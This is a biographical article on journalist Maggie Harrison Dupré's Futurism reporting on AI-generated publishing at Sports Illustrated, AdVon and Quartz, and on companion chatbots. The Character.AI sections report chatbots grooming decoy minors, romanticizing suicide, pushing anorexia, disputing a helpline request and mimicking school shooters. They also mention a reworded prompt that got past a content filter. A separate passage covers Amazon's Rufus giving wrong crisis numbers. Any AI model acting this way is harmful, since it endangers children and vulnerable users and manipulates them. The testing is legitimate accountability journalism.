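# Maggie Harrison Dupré: career and AI reporting at Futurism

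## Education, arrival at Futurism and the move to AI reporting

Maggie Harrison Dupré is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Futurism, a science and technology news site. Most of her reporting is about AI-generated content (text or images made mainly by generative AI, even if a person later edits them) or harm to chatbot users. Her investigation of fake authors at *Sports Illustrated*, who had invented biographies and portraits, won a 2024 Mirror Award. She has since reported on the chatbot company Character.AI and on ChatGPT users who developed delusions. Futurism first published her as Maggie Harrison, so older citations of her stories may use that name.

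### Futurism and its owners

Futurism started in 2014 as a science page on Reddit and has been sold twice. The first buyer, in 2019, was Singularity University, a business co-founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and backed by Google and Deloitte. It offered training, events and services to companies and consumers. According to Digiday's *Gravity blanket seller Futurism acquired by Singularity University*, Futurism was to make and distribute branded content for Singularity's members and clients. Futurism had also sold weighted "gravity blankets", but it spun that business off as a separate company in 2018.

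Recurrent Ventures, a venture-backed digital media company, announced the second purchase on 26 July 2021. Press Gazette's *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021) said the price was undisclosed and listed *Popular Science*, *Outdoor Life* and *Field & Stream* among Recurrent's other titles. The Daily Beast's *Futurism bought by VC backed firm Recurrent Ventures* described Futurism as "popular but niche" and said Recurrent had bought 18 media brands over several years.

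Recurrent still appears to own Futurism. In June 2026, Recurrent's *What we do* listed Futurism as the company's science and technology brand, and a Recurrent privacy notice appears at the top of Harrison Dupré's 10 September story, *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026).

Futurism earns part of its income from affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys a product through them. The site discloses this at the foot of its pages. The arrangement is common and not a sign of bad practice, but it means Harrison Dupré's employer shares a source of revenue with some of the publishers she has investigated.

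The site publishes many short news items and far fewer investigations. A short item typically covers something another person has already said or published. In January 2026, for example, Futurism ran stories on a former central bank analyst's warning about the discovery of alien life and on an asset manager's long post predicting financial trouble at OpenAI. Harrison Dupré writes both short items and investigations. Her staff biography lists nine pieces dated between 8 and 17 January 2025, including one on Google's AI misjudging the size of baby elephants and one on the American Psychological Association asking US regulators to investigate chatbots that claim to offer therapy.

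Futurism's headlines are a poor guide to how much reporting went into an article. They use the same mocking, informal tone for a quick item about a search error as for a story that took weeks of interviews. Anyone assessing Harrison Dupré's work therefore has to look at the evidence behind each article, which varies a great deal.

### Education and first stories

Harrison Dupré attended the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where she played field hockey. UMass Athletics' *Maggie Harrison* lists her as a freshman in 2015 and a senior in the autumn of 2018. On the usual four-year schedule, she would have finished in the spring of 2019. The public record does not include her degree subject or any journalism she did before Futurism.

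Futurism has not published the date Harrison Dupré started there, but she was writing for the site by early June 2022. The earliest stories in her author archive, *More from Maggie Harrison Dupré*, are undated in the listing, but several cover events from the first days of that month. They include Sheryl Sandberg's departure from Meta, which Sandberg announced on 1 June, the hologram of Queen Elizabeth II that rode through London during the Platinum Jubilee celebrations a few days later, and NASA's choice of two companies to make spacesuits for its Moon landings. She may have started slightly earlier, since an archive of this kind can lose old items.

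Very little of this early work concerned AI. Her first stories were about a planned NASA mission to Venus, a company that wants to fling satellites into orbit, a vast organism living off Australia and nicotine use among American teenagers. The next few in Futurism's archive include stories on microplastics in Antarctica and a giant tortoise that scientists had thought extinct. Only one of the 18 earliest headlines has an obvious link to AI, for a report on Chinese scientists who had built an automated system for cloning pigs. She was writing general science news and seems to have covered whatever came up that day.

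### From general science to AI

One of her first articles on AI, which later became her beat, was a 2022 piece about LaMDA, a Google chatbot. LaMDA was in the news because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had publicly said it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him that July. The company had not yet released LaMDA to the general public, so there were no ordinary users to report on. But the affair concerned what one person came to believe after long conversations with a chatbot, a theme Harrison Dupré returned to in 2025 with a much larger group of people.

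Futurism began covering AI in publishing in January 2023, when Dupré's colleague Frank Landymore reported that the technology news site CNET had been publishing personal finance explainers written by AI. The articles ran under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to open a note on the page to learn that software had produced the text. Jon Christian, an editor at Futurism, then checked the articles and found basic mistakes. One explainer stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, but the correct figure is $300. CNET reviewed 77 of the articles and issued corrections on 41.

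The CNET story mattered for Harrison Dupré's later work because it gave a small newsroom a subject on which larger outlets followed its lead. It also showed that this kind of reporting could be done with few resources, by closely reading public web pages. She covered AI in publishing during 2023 and used a similar approach that November for the *Sports Illustrated* investigation, adding sources inside the business.

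By the following year, her move to AI reporting was nearly complete. One page of her Futurism archive, covering roughly October 2024 to May 2025, has sixty-odd headlines. About fifty concern AI in some form, and a dozen name Character.AI. The non-AI headlines include several on Elon Musk's role in the US government, one on a swallowed camera that stayed in a man's intestines for six months, and two on a vape with a virtual pet inside it. She still covered some general news, but the proportions of AI and general news had reversed since 2022.

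Several of her AI stories from this period were about publishers. She reported that the business site *Quartz* was running AI-generated articles based on other AI-generated content, and later that it had fired its writers. Others covered how AI-generated content was affecting services such as Pinterest and Google's image search. She also reported on chatbots during the same months.

In her Futurism staff biography, *Maggie Harrison Dupré*, she describes AI as a "cultural and business force" and says she has followed how it is changing the media industry and, more broadly, how people share information and relate to one another. That broader interest covers her chatbot reporting as well as her media reporting. She also lists public health policy, the role of new technology in politics, climate change and the environment as interests, which are closer to the subjects she started with.

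### Editors and co-authors

Christian has been the most important colleague for her AI work. He was already one of Futurism's leaders before she arrived. *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University* (Hebert, 2021), a press release for the new owner, named him along with James Del and Foster Kamer. Kamer was editor-in-chief in 2024. In his Futurism biography, Christian says he edits, assigns and scouts for stories, and occasionally writes. He adds that he often collaborates on reporting that appears under colleagues' names, and that he has become increasingly interested in how AI is shaping media and the web.

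An editor may have done some of the reporting for a story that carries only Harrison Dupré's name, and she usually writes "we" when describing what Futurism did. The two occasionally share a byline. They did in early 2025 for a story about Amazon's AI giving a wrong crisis hotline number in response to a query about suicide, and again in September 2026 for a report on a company called Brown Brothers Media. There is no public account of how they divided the work in either case.

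### Job titles, public appearances and present role

Harrison Dupré was a staff writer in June 2024. By January 2025 she was a senior staff writer, according to a version of her Futurism biography that includes stories up to the 17th of that month. The biography also lists NPR, CNN, the BBC and the CBC as places where she has discussed her reporting. She contributed to the 2025 edition of Predictions for Journalism, an annual series in which Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about the news business, asks journalists and media researchers what they expect in the coming year.

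She was still reporting on AI for Futurism in the autumn of 2026. Her bylines from those months give no job title, and the latest one on record is from January 2025. Like much of her chatbot work, the September story about Meta started from one user's experience of a product. After Kalie Robins shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta's AI began prompting her to look up information about her own family.

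Later that month she returned to AI in publishing with *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (2026), which listed the sites Futurism had linked to a company that buys struggling news outlets and fills them with AI-generated articles. On 30 September, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. In October, after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, she looked back on her reporting about it in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026).

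Harrison Dupré's most recent known byline is from 3 November 2026. Her *Did Haley Stevens Use AI to Write Her Blog Post* (2026) examined a post in which Stevens, a member of Congress, explained her endorsement of Mike Rogers. The evidence for AI authorship came from Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Such a program can only give a probability, and the article stayed within that limit by phrasing its headline as a question and describing the use of AI as likely.

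## Fake authors and AI-written articles: evidence from published pages and insiders

Harrison Dupré's investigation of *Sports Illustrated* grew out of a dispute at another publisher. In October 2023, staff at the newspaper company Gannett noticed product reviews on the *USA Today* website under names that did not seem to belong to real people. Gannett said a marketing firm, AdVon Commerce, had supplied them. In a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald, a Gannett spokesperson said AdVon had given assurances that the text was not AI-generated. Futurism began looking into AdVon and soon found similar reviews at *Sports Illustrated*, which Arena Group published at the time.

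Arena was already using AI openly elsewhere. In early 2023, its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn, told The Wall Street Journal that the plan was not to "crank out AI content". Futurism found that the first AI-generated health article at another Arena title, *Men's Journal*, was full of errors, and Arena issued a long correction.

### The *Sports Illustrated* investigation

Futurism's story, published on 27 November 2023, drew on two anonymous sources who had been involved in producing the reviews. One of them, in a passage that the journalism institute Poynter reprinted, said there were "a lot" of fake authors and described the portraits and made-up biographies at the foot of the articles.

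Harrison Dupré could check that account against the magazine's own pages. Her main example was Drew Ortiz, a product reviewer whose biography presented him as a keen camper who often went back to his parents' farm. She found no social media account for him and no articles anywhere else, though this is weak evidence by itself because a real person may keep a low profile or write under a pen name. The stronger evidence was his portrait, which was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots, listed as a "neutral white young-adult male with short brown hair and blue eyes."

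In the summer of 2023, Ortiz's profile page began redirecting to one for "Sora Tanaka", supposedly a fitness expert. Her portrait was for sale on the same website as Ortiz's. A profile with no portrait later replaced Tanaka's. At each change, the magazine moved the existing articles to the new name without an editor's note. This is the best evidence in the story that the authors were invented, because a camper named Ortiz and a fitness expert named Tanaka cannot each have written the same article.

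After Futurism sent questions to Arena, all the authors with AI-generated portraits disappeared from the site. Arena gave no explanation at the time. Santa Clara University's *Authenticity in the AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap* pointed out that readers could still see the deleted pages in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages.

Harrison Dupré found the same pattern at *TheStreet*, a financial site that Arena had bought in 2019. Its reviewers included a "stay-at-home dad" named Domino Abrams and a first-grade teacher named Nicole Merrifield, both with portraits from the headshot website. An article under Merrifield's name listed five ways to improve one's finances and numbered each one "1".

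The evidence that AI had written the articles was much thinner. Only one of the two insiders is quoted on this, saying the content was "absolutely AI-generated". PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* described this source as a person at the magazine, but Harrison Dupré had said only that the person was involved in creating the content. The difference matters because, according to a notice on the reviews, the magazine's editorial staff had no part in them.

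The closing paragraphs of Harrison Dupré's story treated the use of AI to write the articles as a fact, which went further than her published evidence allowed. The story included no drafts or internal records. The articles' prose was odd, and one Ortiz review warned that volleyball is hard to take up "without an actual ball to practice with", but a badly paid person in a hurry could have written that. The evidence she obtained over the following months made the claim considerably stronger.

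### Arena's denial and the dismissals

Arena replied only after publication. A spokesperson said the report was inaccurate and that the articles were product reviews licensed from AdVon. According to Arena, AdVon had assured it that people wrote and edited all the articles and that AdVon checked its content with AI-detection software. AdVon had let some writers use pen names to protect their privacy. Arena said it did not condone this, was removing the articles and had ended the partnership.

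Futurism added the statement to the story and objected that Arena seemed to have done little more than ask AdVon and accept its answer. Pen names would explain the false names but not the false claims in the profiles, such as years spent outdoors or expertise in nutrition, which gave readers reasons to trust the reviewers. The Santa Clara article called the possible use of AI text the "lesser problem" and the fake authorship the real failure of journalistic ethics. On the day the story came out, Sato (2023) reported for The Verge, a technology news site, that the magazine's reviews were connected to the marketing firm in the Gannett case.

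The union representing the magazine's staff said it was "horrified". Its members had reason to be angry, since the reviews appeared under the same magazine's name as their own reporting.

Within about two weeks, Arena dismissed four executives. Operations president Andrew Kraft, media president Rob Barrett and corporate counsel Julie Fenster left in early December, and the board dismissed Levinsohn on 11 December. Many headlines tied the dismissals to Futurism's story, including the one for *Sports Illustrated publisher fires its CEO, fourth executive to leave* (Morris, 2023), which included the phrase "fallout from AI-generated articles".

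Arena did not connect Levinsohn's dismissal to the AI story. NBC New York's *Sports Illustrated publisher fires CEO in latest round of exec terminations* noted that the company gave no reason for dismissing him. The board said only that it had acted to improve "operational efficiency and revenue". Fast Forward's *CEO Out as Sports Illustrated Faces Backlash Over AI-Generated Content* reported that Arena called the earlier departures unrelated to the AI affair, though other coverage does not confirm this. Levinsohn's farewell post, quoted in Ahmed's *Arena Group chairman/CEO Levinsohn fired* (2023), did not mention AI either, but it did mention that Arena had announced the sale of a majority stake the month before. A change of ownership is a common reason for replacing executives. The AI story may well have contributed, but the public evidence for that is the timing.

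The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Levinsohn's interim replacement, Manoj Bhargava, had resigned before mass layoffs in January 2024. Arena then lost the right to publish *Sports Illustrated*, and a new publisher rehired much of the staff.

### Inside AdVon

Harrison Dupré's follow-up appeared on 8 May 2024, and Nieman Lab recommended it in *What We’re Reading*. She had spent months interviewing current and former AdVon workers, collecting internal documents and searching for the company's fake authors on other sites.

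AdVon supplied publishers with large numbers of product reviews aimed at people searching Google for phrases such as "best ab roller". The publishers' reputations helped the reviews rank well, and the reviews made money through affiliate links. Google calls this "site reputation abuse". Harrison Dupré also reported that AdVon's founders, Ben Faw and Eric Spurling, ran a second company, SellerRocket, which charged Amazon sellers a fee when an article featuring their product went live, then monthly fees. A reader would have taken such an article for independent advice. AdVon's workers told her they had not tried the products.

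According to the workers, AdVon had an internal AI system called MEL. One of them first wrote reviews for a few pennies a word. AdVon then moved this writer to correcting MEL's drafts for less money, and asked for detailed notes on their errors. The writer believed that AdVon used the notes to improve MEL. Once the system worked without this help, AdVon let the writer go.

In a training video for MEL, an AdVon manager typed the headline "Best Bicycles for Kids", pasted in links to products on Amazon, and then clicked buttons to generate the introduction and the other parts of the review. She told trainees to regenerate any passage that made no sense. In the same video, MEL listed "lightweight and maneuverable" among a vacuum cleaner's strengths and top-heavy among its weaknesses.

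The published reviews contained mistakes that fit this process. Two reviews of weightlifting belts in the Tacoma *News Tribune* switched partway through to advice about belts for holding up trousers. Five microwave reviews in the *Rock Hill Herald* all switched to discussing conventional ovens and told readers they could use aluminum foil. Together with the video, these mistakes point strongly to automated writing, though a person copying from one review to the next could also repeat an error.

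AdVon used the same fake authors for several clients. Harrison Dupré traced its work to *Us Weekly*, the celebrity site *Hollywood Life* and the *Los Angeles Times*, which said it had dropped AdVon because the work was unsatisfactory. After the complaints at Gannett, some of the invented names were replaced with the names of real people, including two apparent relatives of Faw. AdVon did not answer when she asked whether these people had written the articles.

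The largest response came from McClatchy, which owns regional newspapers across the United States. After receiving Futurism's questions, it removed hundreds of AdVon pieces from more than 20 papers, including the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*. The pieces carried the bylines of at least 14 fake authors. McClatchy also said it was ending its business relationship with AdVon. The company could see its own records and had no obvious reason to delete so much work if the complaint was groundless, but it did not say in its statement that AI had written the articles.

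Futurism's owner, Recurrent, had worked with AdVon in 2022 and was still testing shopping content with the firm for some of its other brands. Futurism disclosed this at the end of both stories. When Dupré contacted Faw, he stressed his personal and financial ties to Recurrent's leadership. She took this as an attempt to hamper the reporting, but said that nobody at Recurrent interfered.

### AdVon's defense

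AdVon's account changed as Harrison Dupré obtained more evidence. Spurling at first said the company's AI products were for retailers and entirely separate from its work for publishers. After she told AdVon about the training video, he said the company did provide AI-assisted work to some publishers, but only those that wanted it, and never to *Sports Illustrated*. AdVon did not dispute that the magazine's authors were fake or that their portraits were AI-generated. Its lawyers gave Futurism seven days to retract the *Sports Illustrated* story, but the deadline passed and no lawsuit followed.

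One of the lawyers also sent screenshots of Google Docs editing histories, which record when text enters a document, to show that people had written the reviews. In one, a volleyball review of about 2,200 words appeared between 5:04 and 5:09 a.m., a rate of 440 words a minute. Harrison Dupré put the world record for typing at 300. A review of golf mats appeared in two minutes. The lawyer then suggested that the writers had drafted the reviews in another program and pasted them in. That is plausible, but pasting AI-generated text would leave the same record. Harrison Dupré asked for the editing histories of the original drafts, and AdVon did not reply.

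AdVon's claim that it had not used MEL for content before 2023 is harder to believe. A former freelancer's LinkedIn profile described revising more than 300 AI-written shopping articles in 2021. Another training video, from December 2022, showed a review titled "Best Yoga Mats" in AdVon's publishing system. The byline was Damon Ward, one of the fake authors from *Sports Illustrated*, and the source was listed as "AI".

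This was the most direct evidence Harrison Dupré found about any single article, but the review was for *Yoga Journal*. The magazine's owner, Outside Inc, said it had not known AdVon was using AI, which contradicts AdVon's claim that publishers always chose how much AI to allow. The video shows that AdVon put a fake *Sports Illustrated* author's name on AI text for another client. This is good reason to doubt what AdVon said about *Sports Illustrated*, but it does not establish how AdVon produced the reviews there.

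The Verge's own investigation, *The chum king behind those AI articles*, published in July 2024, supported the main points of Harrison Dupré's account. A former AdVon employee said the reviews AdVon described as human work were nearly identical to ones the employee had made with MEL. Others said they had rewritten Amazon listings without testing anything, or that MEL had picked the products. The Verge also found that the registered agent for a company called Seller Rocket shared a name with an AdVon operations specialist. It noted that if brands had paid to appear in the reviews, failing to tell readers would break US consumer protection law.

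The Verge also reported that one former AdVon writer denied using AI there, so at least some of the company's articles were probably written by people. Faw told The Verge that the company sold "human-only, AI-enhanced, and hybrid" services and that its affiliate income helped pay for newsrooms.

Much of The Verge's new material concerned Faw's earlier career at BestReviews, a product review site he helped build. In 2019, staff found thousands of unexplained links in the site's articles, many to businesses connected with Faw. People with knowledge of the conversations said Faw blamed an outside marketing firm. According to a former associate's lawsuit, Faw owned a third of that firm.

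### The Mirror Award

The *Sports Illustrated* story won a Mirror Award in June 2024. Syracuse University's Newhouse School of Public Communications gives these awards for reporting on the media industry, and journalists and journalism educators choose the winners. The school's *Past Winners* lists Harrison Dupré under "Best Story on Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Journalism and the Media", one of two special topics that year.

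The other finalists were a *New York Times* team and Peter Kafka, for his work at Vox, according to a Recurrent press release, *Futurism Named 2024 Mirror Award Winner for its Groundbreaking Reporting* (Hebert, 2024). The release credits Harrison Dupré as the writer and Jon Christian as the editor, while the Newhouse School's list names only her. The award was for the November story, not the AdVon investigation, which appeared after the school had chosen its finalists. AdVon did not dispute the part of her reporting that supports the winning headline, "Sports Illustrated Published Articles by Fake, AI-Generated Writers".

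It was the only award listed in her Futurism biography as of January 2025, and no later award or nomination is known. Syracuse University's *Newhouse School Announces Winners of 2026 Mirror Awards* (2026) does not mention her. The prize for best single article that year went to Jesse Barron of *The New York Times Magazine* for a story about a teenager's death and a chatbot, a subject Harrison Dupré had also covered.

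### *Quartz* and openly labeled AI articles

In January 2025 Harrison Dupré wrote about *Quartz*, a business news site whose owner, G/O Media, was openly publishing AI-generated articles. They ran under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", with a note that the technology was experimental and might get things wrong. According to Roush (2025), in *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz*, Riley MacLeod of the news site Aftermath had reported this first and counted 22 such articles in a day.

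*Quartz* admitted using AI, so Harrison Dupré could concentrate on the quality of its articles, which listed their sources at the top. In *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop*, she followed those links and found that several led to Devdiscourse, a site that also appeared to rely on automated text. A Devdiscourse report on the drug company Novo Nordisk carried an AI-generated picture of the company's logo with the name spelled "NORDIISK". Devdiscourse labeled its pictures as AI-generated but not its articles, so she had to infer that the text was AI-generated. Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* also reported that some of *Quartz*'s sources were AI-generated.

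Harrison Dupré's next article, *Quartz Just Published an AI-Generated Article That Absolutely Butchers the Situation*, examined errors in a story about two NASA astronauts. Faults in Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had kept them on the International Space Station for months, but *Quartz* told readers that NASA had extended their mission for maintenance work and did not mention Boeing's part in the delay. It also described a spacewalk as the astronauts' first, although both had done spacewalks before. Harrison Dupré wrote that this mistake probably came from an Associated Press report, which had called it their first spacewalk together. The AI-generated version dropped the word "together".

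G/O Media sold *Quartz* that spring to Redbrick, a Canadian software company. TheWrap's *Quartz Sold by G/O Media to 4th Owner Since 2018* reported that only two editorial employees kept their jobs. The union accused G/O's chief executive of loading the site with "AI slop" before selling it. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop*, placed the layoffs in a pattern of poor AI content followed by job cuts. She was careful to describe only the order of events, and there is no evidence that the AI articles caused the layoffs. G/O had been selling most of its sites, and many of those sales also led to job losses.

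Harrison Dupré's main work on AI-generated media in 2026 was her September reporting on Brown Brothers Media. Two months later, her article on Haley Stevens's blog post relied on a detection program. Published pages can expose an invented author or a false statement, but they rarely show how someone produced a particular text. Insiders can describe a company's usual practice, as AdVon's workers did. To prove that AI wrote a given *Sports Illustrated* review, she would have needed AdVon's production records for it or the testimony of the person who handled it.

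## Character.AI and young users: evidence from product tests and court filings

Harrison Dupré could test Character.AI herself because anyone with an email address could open an account, whereas she had needed insiders to learn how AdVon made its reviews. She tested it repeatedly from the autumn of 2024, often posing as a teenager, while families were suing the company over what had happened to their children.

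### Character.AI, Google and the Garcia lawsuit

Character.AI hosts companion chatbots, which play a character or a friend in an ongoing personal conversation. Users create the characters, and the company's language model writes the replies. The minimum age in the United States was 13, and the company checked it only by asking new users for their date of birth.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had refused to release a chatbot they built there. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders, as Harrison Dupré explained in *Google Has Deep Ties to AI Startup Accused to Causing Teen Suicide*. Futurism's headlines often call Character.AI "Google-backed". Google told Futurism that it owned no stake in Character.AI, had no part in developing the startup's products and had not used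 the licensed technology in Google products.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida attorney, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Garcia learned only after his death about his relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbot had emotionally and sexually abused him and had brought up suicide first. Chat logs in the lawsuit show long romantic and sexual exchanges. The logs are good evidence of what the conversations contained, but the parties agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the conversations caused his death.

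Michigan Public (2024) reported that the same attorneys filed a second suit in Texas that December. One of the two families alleged that their son began to harm himself after a chatbot introduced the idea. The other said chatbots had shown sexual content to their daughter, who was nine when she first used the service.

### Chatbots on suicide themes

Character.AI responded to Garcia's suit with safety updates, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line. Harrison Dupré soon tested the pop-up for *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. She found some profiles on the site that glamorized suicide and others that claimed expertise in preventing it. In a first round of 16 conversations with chatbots that promised support, the pop-up appeared three times, and she could ignore it and continue the conversation. One chatbot that claimed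 such expertise argued with her when she asked for a helpline.

Dupré told another chatbot that she was 15, and it continued to romanticize suicide. That exchange is weaker evidence about ordinary use because she had suggested a change of wording that helped the chatbot get past the content filter. Kelly Green, a suicide researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who reviewed the chatbots and conversations, said that dwelling on suicide reinforces suicidal thinking and that teenagers reluctant to talk to adults might find such chatbots especially attractive.

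Character.AI did not answer Harrison Dupré's questions, but after she sent them, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up. The company probably acted on her questions, though it never said so. All the profiles she had found were still online when the story appeared.

### The grooming investigation

Her Futurism investigation, *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users*, appeared in November 2024. The chatbots were easy to identify because their public profiles described an interest in abusing children. She wrote that a simple text filter could have caught them.

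Next, she talked to them through a decoy account, telling one chatbot that she was 15 and another that she was 16. The first flattered her, asked her to keep their conversations secret and moved on to sexual subjects. She had given it some openings, such as saying she was shy and lonely. The second began a sexual scenario unprompted. Character.AI's filter occasionally blocked a reply, but the platform then invited her to generate another until one got through.

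Harrison Dupré showed the profiles and chat logs to Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a Purdue University professor who studies online child sex offenders. Seigfried-Spellar called the exchanges "definitely grooming behavior". She worried that children could come to see abuse as normal, and that offenders could use the chatbots to practice.

A crisis public relations firm answering Harrison Dupré's questions for Character.AI said the company had removed the characters, and conceded that its moderation should have caught some of the terms in their profiles. This response is the strongest evidence in the story because it does not depend on anything the decoy said.

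Harrison Dupré then checked the company's claim and found one of the flagged chatbots still online. It disappeared after she asked why. Fresh searches turned up more similar profiles, which the company also promised to review. One was still available later that month, with more than 80,000 conversations logged, she reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*.

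### Pro-anorexia and school shooter chatbots

Later in November, Harrison Dupré used keyword searches to find chatbots that promoted anorexia. She set the decoy's age to 16 and gave a height and weight in the healthy range. The chatbots told her to lose weight and recommended dangerous diets, Futurism reported. Others claimed to support people with eating disorders, and one of these told her not to trust doctors.

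Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, said people who looked for such chatbots were probably already at high risk. Alexis Conasan, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, warned that even well-meant diet advice could do harm. The public relations firm again promised to remove characters that broke the rules. Character.AI took down some of the characters Harrison Dupré had flagged and left others up.

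In December, Dupré reported on self-harm chatbots and then, on the 17th, on chatbots modeled on school shooters and their victims. For the second story, Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), she used an account listed as belonging to a 14-year-old. The account could open every shooter chatbot she found, and the site did not react when she said she intended to attack a school. Many of the chatbots presented killers as friends or romantic partners. Others used the full names and photographs of murdered children.

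Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told her that a chatbot would not cause someone to commit one. He thought it might "lower the threshold" for a person already considering violence. Character.AI did not reply to her email, but it deactivated the chatbots she had listed there that were modeled on the Sandy Hook killer. Two more by the same creator stayed online, as did the creator's account.

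### What the tests leave open

A single successful test shows that a safeguard can fail. Estimating how often it fails for real teenagers requires knowing how many use the site, which chatbots they choose and what they type. Character.AI would not disclose what share of its users were under 18.

The chat counts on public profiles are only a rough substitute, because they do not show users' ages and one person can start many chats. They are also easy to misread. Futurism interpreted a figure of 244,500 on one creator's profile as the number of chats that person had held, while Gizmodo wrote that the creator's chatbots had logged more than 200,000 chats.

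Character.AI has argued that testers elicit the bad replies themselves. In December 2024, it told CBS News that users often wrote prompts to get such responses. The following year, a company representative responded to another group's investigation by saying this kind of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior", Futurism reported.

The objection has some force where Harrison Dupré steered the conversation, but less where a chatbot began a sexual scenario unprompted or Character.AI's homepage recommended more shooter chatbots to her underage account. Those recommendations may still have been based on what the account had already opened. In early 2025, she also reported that the company was emailing minors to recommend shooter chatbots.

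The tests provide even less evidence of harm, since an adult using a decoy account cannot show how a conversation affects a child. Sonneville noted that researchers had not yet studied the effects of pro-anorexia chatbots well, although similar material in older formats increases the risk of disordered eating. The lawsuits concern real children, but they contain one side's account of a few severe cases, and a death can have several causes.

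### Parental controls, a Google paper and Amazon's chatbot

In the spring of 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the site and with which characters. The child had to switch it on. For *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, Harrison Dupré tested it with a decoy minor's account. The parent was notified when the decoy turned the feature off, as the company had promised, but received no immediate notification when the decoy signed out and used a new account.

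The emails did not include the content of chats. Harrison Dupré accepted that teenagers might need this privacy, but she pointed out that a chatbot's name often gives little idea of what it discusses. The test supports her headline well, because the question was only whether a child could get around the controls.

For *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, she relied on a paper about persuasive AI that researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory had published in April 2024, about four months before the licensing deal. The researchers warned about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. They also wrote that children were easier to manipulate than adults, and that a chatbot could persuade a user to commit suicide.

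Google would not tell Harrison Dupré whether its leaders had known about the paper before they approved the deal. The paper shows that some of Google's researchers understood the danger, but it does not show that the people who approved the payment had read it or that anyone at Google had applied it to Character.AI.

Harrison Dupré and Jon Christian tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in a similar way in early 2025. They posed as a person threatening suicide, and Rufus often responded with a crisis line number that had too many digits. In one conversation it gave the correct number, then recommended a potentially dangerous product when they asked for one. Amazon told Futurism that it had tested Rufus for such problems before launch and had now updated it to provide the correct hotline. When the reporters tried again, they frequently got what looked like a prewritten message with the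 right number.

### Changes at Character.AI and the senators' letters

Character.AI announced a second set of changes in November 2024, after Futurism's stories on suicide and grooming. It promised a separate model for users under 18, a clearer disclaimer and a reminder after an hour of use. In January 2025, it restricted minors' access to chatbots based on real people and fandom characters. Futurism described the earlier safety updates as a response to both the lawsuits and its own reporting. Character.AI did remove chatbots that Harrison Dupré had flagged, which supports part of that claim. The evidence linking the broader changes to her work is mostly their timing.

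On 2 April 2025, Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to the companion chatbot companies Character.AI, Chai and Luka, the maker of Replika. They asked each company what safety measures it had introduced and when, how well these worked, what data it had used to train its models and who was responsible for safety. In the letter to Chai (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, 2025), they cited "recent reports of self-harm" and a 14-year-old's suicide but did not name a news outlet. In *Senators Demand Safety Records from AI Chatbot Apps as Controversy Grows*, Harrison Dupré connected the letters to the families' lawsuits.

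That October, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, and the ban took effect on 25 November. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban* that the company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators but didn't name an outlet or mention the lawsuits. Her article misdated Garcia's suit to October 2025, a year late. Futurism was one of several outlets examining the company by then. Fortune (2025) noted that earlier in October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter posing as a child.

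The shooter chatbots remained on the site after these changes. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harm, found several. Futurism then reported finding more with a keyword search, including 24 from a single account that were based on mass killers. CNN also found that Character.AI's chatbots had helped with 83.3% of testers' requests about targets and weapons. The tests did not measure how often ordinary users ask for or receive such help.

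### The settlement and bankruptcy

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit in January 2026. The companies also agreed to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause.

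Other suits against Character.AI were still open that March. On 13 October, Harrison Dupré reported the company's bankruptcy in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A US bankruptcy filing usually pauses lawsuits against the company that files, but does not automatically protect other defendants such as Google.

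## ChatGPT and delusions: evidence from interviews and chat transcripts

Harrison Dupré's next subject, beginning in 2025, was ChatGPT users who had lost touch with reality. She relied on interviews and saved transcripts of users' conversations with the chatbot. Decoy accounts could show how a chatbot replied to a supposed teenager, but they were of little use here because a delusion develops over days or weeks in someone who believes what the chatbot writes.

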